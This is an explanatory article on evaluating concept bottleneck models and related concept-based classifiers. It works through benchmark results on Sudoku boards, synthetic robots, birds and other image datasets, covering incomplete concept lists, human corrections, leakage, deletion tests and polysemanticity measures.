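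In the Sudoku task, which represents automation, the model labels the boards where its confidence passes a threshold and defers the rest to a person. The threshold is chosen so that 99% of the model's labels should be right. Coverage is the share of boards the model labels, and work saved is coverage minus the average share of concepts the person checks per board. Suppose the model labels 80 of 100 boards, and a person checks three concepts on each of the other 20, which lets the model label four more. Coverage is then 84%, the person has checked an average of 2.2% of the concepts per board, and the work saved is 81.8%.

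Both tasks are much simpler than real ones, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the absolute figures may be too optimistic. The benchmarks are more useful for finding out why a model fails.

### When the list leaves something out

The robot models learned from two concept lists. The "true list" has seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. The "annotators' list" has the concepts people would plausibly write down after seeing the training robots, which had only six of the ten foot shapes. It replaces "pointy or flat" with six concepts, one for each of those shapes.

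| | True list | Annotators' list |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, no corrections | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| CBM, up to one concept corrected | 91.8% | 83.5% |
| CBM, all concepts corrected | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| Black box | 88% | 88% |

In the test set, 40% of robots had a foot shape that did not appear in training. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly "absent", so the head cannot determine whether the feet are pointy. The corrected CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

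The labelling rule implies that a better detector could not have helped. If all combinations of features are equally common, the best possible guess without the foot shape is right about 77% of the time, which is what the CBM achieved. The true list is also incomplete because it omits elbows, which limits accuracy to about 93%. The corrected CBM came within a percentage point of that limit.

An upstream test would give a perfect score to a detector that recognised everything on the annotators' list. To check the list itself, an evaluator can fit a classifier on the true concept labels and compare it with a black box. If the classifier does worse, as on PartImageNet, the list is missing something. Doing better does not prove that the list is complete, since the CBM given the true labels beat the black box even though the list omitted elbows. The test set also needs cases that the annotators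 never saw, because their list works well on robots with the six familiar foot shapes.

A CEM's vectors can carry information that the list omits, and a probe can find it even when the CEM's own head has not learned to use it. A probe fitted on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat with at least 99% accuracy. But when Skirzyński and colleagues fitted the probe on the training robots and tested it on unfamiliar feet, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four runs. The CEM's head also learned only from the training robots, and even with perfect corrections the CEM did not outperform the black box.

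### Errors on the concept that matters

Mean concept accuracy weights all concepts equally, though some matter more to the task than others. The effect of an error on each concept can be calculated from the robot rule. The table shows this effect for a detector that guesses at random on one of the seven concepts and gets the other six right, assuming that the head makes the best use of true concepts.

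| Concept guessed at random | Mean concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% |
| Knees | 93% | 84% |
| Antennae | 93% | 82% |
| Foot shape | 93% | 77% |

The real detector did no better than chance on knees, and the CBM's accuracy before corrections was 84.5%. Errors on knees alone can therefore account for almost the whole shortfall. Knees have the smallest weight on the list, but the other concepts hardly needed correcting.

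This is why the simulated expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible gain and the equally accurate language model's corrections recovered only 11%. On the true list, with one correction per robot, the expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it to 83.9%. When their answers about knees were exchanged, accuracy was 84.0% with the expert's corrections and 88.5% with the language model's. Exchanging their answers about any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

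More corrections from the expert also lowered accuracy. It was only 86.0% when the expert corrected all the concepts, presumably because the expert's 80% accuracy was lower than the detector's on the concepts other than knees. An evaluator who plans to rely on human corrections should measure how accurate the person and the detector are on each concept, and ask for corrections only where the person is better.

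The value of a concept also depends on the head. Skirzyński and colleagues trained another head that could not give knees a negative weight, a constraint that a practitioner might choose because both types of robot can have knees. The weight became zero, so this head did not use a concept that the detector predicted no better than chance, and it was more accurate than the unconstrained head before corrections. But correcting all concepts raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained head, which ended up more accurate. The better head therefore depends on whether anyone will correct the concepts, even though the detector is the same in both cases.

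To find the concept that matters for a single prediction, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez run several detectors with the same head and measure how much the predicted labels disagree. They then replace one concept's score with its average over all detectors and measure again. For the Groove-billed Ani, averaging the "grey legs" score reduced the disagreement by 0.18, one of the largest reductions for any single concept in that run. The average disagreement over all test images was 0.305.

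### How small errors add up

If the detector gets each Sudoku condition wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a board is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{27}.$$

On a valid board, a single error makes the rule give the wrong label. With an error rate of 1% per concept, the rule therefore mislabels 24% of valid boards, and with 3% it mislabels 56%. For the rule to mislabel less than 1% of them, the detector would need an error rate below 0.04% per concept. The rule mislabels invalid boards less often, because each violates at least two conditions and the detector has to miss all of them.

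Real errors are not independent. Skirzyński and colleagues drew the boards at two resolutions and counted how many had at least one wrong concept:

| Resolution | Concept accuracy | Boards with an error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels per cell | 97.5% | 25.4% | 50% |
| 10 pixels per cell | 92.3% | 58.7% | 89% |

A misread digit can affect its row, its column and its block at once, so errors cluster. Boards with errors averaged about 2.7 wrong concepts at the higher resolution and 3.5 at the lower one. Clustering helps on this task because the same number of errors spoils fewer boards, but mean concept accuracy is the same whether errors cluster or not.

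An evaluator needs no task labels to count the images on which a model gets every concept right, but whether that count matters depends on the task's rule. It matters a great deal for Sudoku and for document checks, where one missing signature can invalidate a form. It is too strict for the robots, since a mistake about knees changes the best prediction for only about 31% of them.

The downstream check is the amount of work saved. Without human help, the CBM saved 79.8% at the higher resolution and 58.8% at the lower one, so a five-point drop in concept accuracy reduced the work saved by 21 points. But the black box saved only 2.6% and 4.3%, so even the weaker concept model was far more useful. Neither result can be inferred from a concept accuracy of 92.3%.

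Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found a similar result for birds. Disagreement among their five detectors averaged 0.033 for a concept and 0.305 for the species. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because the maximum for five detectors is about 0.67 for a yes-or-no concept and 1.61 for a choice among 200 species. As a share of the maximum, disagreement about the species was still about four times as large.

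### What the head does with a correction

Correcting concepts often lowered accuracy when the labels were machine-made, although corrections should help or at least do no harm. Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP to label the concepts on the annotators' list and trained a CBM on the result. Its accuracy was 71.9% before corrections, 60.8% after up to one correction per robot, and 53.6% with all concepts corrected, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

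To find out why, they "corrected" each model with its own answers. They entered "present" if the model gave a concept a probability above 0.5, and "absent" otherwise. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections.

| Model and labels | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, true list | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| CEM, true list | −16.4 | +18.0 |
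| CBM, CLIP's labels | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| CEM, CLIP's labels | −3.6 | −1.0 |

A correction can change the model's answer, and it also replaces a graded score or vector with a standard value for "present" or "absent". Entering the model's own answer makes only the second change. For the CBM with CLIP's labels, that alone caused most of the damage, so its head must have relied on details of the scores beyond yes or no. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that this is leakage. Another possible cause is that their corrections set scores to the 5th or 95th percentile of the training values, which can give the head combinations of scores it was never trained on. Repeating the test with typical scores for "present" and "absent" would help distinguish these explanations.

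The warning sign is that true values do no better than the model's own answers. A loss from those answers alone is not enough to fault a model. The CEM on the true list lost 16.4 points this way, but the true values more than made up for it. The CBM on the true list lost nothing because its head receives only hard scores.

The same thing happened on real images. Skirzyński and colleagues compared CBMs trained on human labels with "label-free" CBMs, whose labels come from CLIP, on images of moles and on 25 bird species:

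| Dataset | Labels | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | Label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| CUB, 25 species | Human | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, 25 species | Label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird results come from a single run, but the reversal is very large. The label-free model is the better choice for someone who only wants species names, but not for someone who wants to correct the model.

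Corrections can also have no effect. In another version of the robot task, 87.5% of robots were Glorps and only three concepts mattered, two of which the detectors could not recognise. One correction per robot raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. ProbCBM, a model that represents each concept as a probability distribution, stayed at 87.5% because it classified every robot as a Glorp. When a person corrects a concept, ProbCBM inserts a learned vector for "present" or "absent". It learns these vectors by matching them to the detector, so the two are almost identical for a concept the detector cannot recognise.

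A model can combine concepts poorly even when the concepts are perfect. When Skirzyński and colleagues set all 27 Sudoku concepts to their true values, the CBM still deferred about 42% of the boards it had deferred at the higher resolution. The CBM's head is a logistic regression, which adds up evidence, so 25 satisfied conditions can outweigh two violations. It gave boards with two violations an 89% chance of being valid.

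Improving the detector would not fix this, but the rule for a valid board is known, so a developer can write it into the head. In an experiment with up to 30% of the training labels flipped, a CBM with the written rule lost no performance, one with a learned head lost about five points, and the black box lost about twenty.

### Deleting and restoring concepts

Corrections show how the head responds to better information. Deletion shows which concepts it relies on. Alshami and colleagues include this test in CBM-Bench under the name "output completeness":

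1. For each concept, set its input to the head to 0 and measure how much the logit of the true class changes. The average absolute change is the concept's utility.
2. Rank the concepts by utility, separately for each class.
3. Delete them in that order and plot accuracy against the number deleted.
4. Start again with every concept deleted, restore them in the same order, and plot that curve too.
5. Summarise each curve by the area under it, which is the average accuracy along the curve.

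If accuracy fell in a straight line to zero, the deletion area would be half the starting accuracy. A much smaller area means the model depends on a few concepts. The table adds the ratio of deletion area to starting accuracy because the published areas are hard to compare without it. AR-CBM is a hard model that predicts concepts one after another.

| Dataset and model | Task accuracy | Deletion area | Ratio | Insertion area |
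|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard CBM | 70% | 0.097 | 0.14 | 0.742 |
| CUB, CEM | 73% | 0.465 | 0.64 | 0.708 |
| CUB, AR-CBM | 72% | 0.088 | 0.12 | 0.719 |
| PartImageNet, standard CBM | 71% | 0.062 | 0.09 | 0.652 |
| PartImageNet, CEM | 75% | 0.502 | 0.67 | 0.668 |
| PartImageNet, AR-CBM | 9% | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.095 |

The CEM stands out on both datasets because it keeps most of its accuracy long after losing its most useful concepts. A short list of important concepts would therefore explain little of what it does. Nothing in its upstream concept accuracy indicates this.

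AR-CBM's deletion area on PartImageNet is excellent only because the model had almost no accuracy to begin with. Relative to its starting accuracy, it does no better than the standard CBM. "Completeness" is also a misleading name, because the curves measure how concentrated the model's evidence is. A model can concentrate its evidence on a few concepts even when the full list of concepts is inadequate for the task.

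The standard CBM's average accuracy along the CUB insertion curve is 74.2%, higher than its accuracy with all concepts in place. This is probably because the ranking of concepts depends on the true class. For a photograph of a crow, the test first restores the concepts that matter most for crows, and that choice reveals part of the answer. A single ranking for all classes would avoid the problem.

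The meaning of setting an input to 0 also depends on the kind of score a model uses. For a hard score or a probability, 0 means "absent", so deleting a concept that was already absent changes nothing. For a logit, 0 means a probability of one half. Anyone comparing models with different kinds of score should repeat the test with each concept's average value instead of 0.

### When the meaning depends on the task

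Every concept so far has had a correct answer, but Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that concepts such as "large", "expensive" or "damaged" may mean different things for different tasks. A scratched telephone is damaged for a shop that resells it but not for a recycler who wants the metal. A detector trained on the shop's labels could score 100% upstream and be nearly useless to the recycler. Inspecting the telephone more closely can't settle which label is right, so the test labels have to come from people who know what the decision is for, and a new task needs new labels.

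A concept can also be unambiguous and present, but irrelevant. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to measure relevance before any concept model is trained. A vision-language model computes the similarity between an image and each concept's name. After standardising the similarities and converting them into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, they compute the entropy

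$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. The task-agnostic score is the average entropy over images. The task-specific score first averages the similarities over all images of a class, so a concept counts for less if it appears in only some of them. Both scores use the 100 strongest concepts, so the maximum is 4.605.

| Concept list | ImageNet100: agnostic / specific | CUB: agnostic / specific | Places365: agnostic / specific |
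|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 / 3.738 | 4.305 / 4.383 | 3.077 / 2.889 |
| Terms from Roman law | 4.504 / 4.545 | 4.491 / 4.526 | 4.505 / 4.547 |
| Random strings | 4.565 / 4.579 | 4.553 / 4.565 | 4.566 / 4.578 |

Both scores rank the relevant list first on every dataset, but the margin on birds is small. The relevant list's entropy of 4.305 there is equivalent to an even spread over 74 concepts, compared with 89 for the Roman law terms. The two scores always agree on the order, so the experiment shows that they can detect nonsense, but not that the task-specific score can find concepts that are present but irrelevant, which is its purpose. Tapli and colleagues add that no single threshold works for all vision-language models. An evaluator can compare lists for one dataset using one such model, but can conclude little from a score on its own.

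Their downstream experiment is more revealing. They replaced the concept list with random strings such as "yeoxs", and a model with a linear detector and a linear head still classified more than 85% of images in ImageNet100, which has 100 classes. If $z$ is the vector of image features, $W_c$ the detector's weights and $W_f$ the head's, the output is

$$W_f W_c\, z = W z,$$

with a single matrix $W = W_f W_c$. With enough concepts, training can reach almost any W whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the detector, and random strings then cost the model about 25 points. That still leaves an accuracy of roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The non-linear step makes the model more sensitive to its concept list, but it does not guarantee that the predictions depend on what the words mean. Retraining with a nonsense list is a cheap test for any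 model that gets its concepts from text.

### Concepts without agreed labels

Some models find their own concepts. Several use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image's features as a combination of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction becomes a concept, and someone has to work out afterwards what it represents. Without agreed labels, evaluators can't compute concept accuracy, so they check whether each concept stands for one thing. A concept that stands for several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

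Alshami and colleagues applied two measures of polysemanticity, and the results conflict. Both start from the 15 images that activate a concept most strongly and the regions responsible for the activation. For the Concept Polysemantic Entropy score, a vision-language model describes the regions, and the score measures how varied the descriptions are. The Visual Polysemanticity Score, which they introduce, measures whether the regions' features, taken from a separate vision network, form distinct clusters. Two models, CFM and MSAE, were among the most polysemantic by the language-based score and the least polysemantic by the visual one.

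Alshami and colleagues favor their own score, which fits earlier user studies better. They also asked 45 people to rate 60 concepts. The ratings correlated at 0.51 with the visual score and 0.18 with the language-based one, with reported p-values of 0.023 and 0.002 respectively. The weaker correlation has the smaller p-value, which is impossible if both come from the same 60 data points, so this comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

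The conflict is partly about what counts as a single concept. A concept that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and awnings might get three descriptions and look polysemantic, although it detects one pattern. It could be ideal for a fashion retailer, while a zoologist would want to split it, so the choice can't be settled by a measure that ignores the purpose.

Good scores for individual concepts also do not guarantee short explanations. CFM had one of the best visual scores, but when Alshami and colleagues deleted each model's most useful concepts, CFM's accuracy fell more slowly than the other models' on CUB and PartImageNet. Its predictions draw on many concepts, so a user who sees only the top five would miss much of the evidence. The models differ in their image features and how many concepts they activate, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. The result is still a good reason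 to run a deletion test on discovered concepts, which requires task labels but no concept labels.

### When a better detector gives a better task model

Heidemann and colleagues consider their inference from a better detector to a better task model safest with independent or sequential training. For a model with hard scores, a simple bound shows how far it holds. The final prediction can be wrong only if the head would be wrong on the true concepts or the detector gets at least one concept wrong. If $\varepsilon_j$ is the error rate for concept j, then

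$$P(\hat y \ne y) \;\le\; P\big(f(c) \ne y\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \varepsilon_j.$$

The term P(f(c) ≠ y) is the error that remains with a perfect detector. It covers both missing concepts and a poor head, and improving the detector does not reduce it. The sum shrinks as the detector improves, so a nearly perfect detector always brings the model close to the accuracy its head and concept list allow. The bound does not establish which of two imperfect detectors will give the more accurate model. The Sudoku detector at the higher resolution has an error rate of only 2.5%, but its sum is already 0.675, and the robot detector that guesses the foot shape has the same sum as the one that guesses knees.

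The inference held in several experiments. All four Sudoku models saved more work at the resolution where the concepts were easier to detect, although for one the difference was not significant without corrections. On the true list of robot concepts, perfect corrections, which simulate a perfect detector, raised the CBM from below the black box to above it. On birds, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that a training method lowered balanced concept accuracy from 91.0% to 89.6% and task accuracy from 70.7% to 69.2%. The method also discouraged the heads from using unreliable concepts, so the detector may not be the only cause of the drop in task accuracy.

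Supplying true concept values failed to improve predictions where the head relied on something other than the concepts, and it made predictions worse for the models trained on CLIP's labels. Learning the concepts can also reduce accuracy on the task. ECBM, which uses one encoding of the image for both concepts and label, was about 8 points more accurate on the annotators' list when Skirzyński and colleagues removed the concept terms from its training loss.

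Before building a better detector, a developer can test whether it would help by giving the existing head the true concepts. If accuracy rises, a better detector is worth having, and correcting one concept at a time shows which concepts to improve first. If accuracy doesn't rise and the head was trained independently, the problem is the concept list or the head's rule. A sequentially trained head may just have adapted to the old detector's mistakes, so the developer should retrain it on the true concepts before concluding that a better detector won't help.
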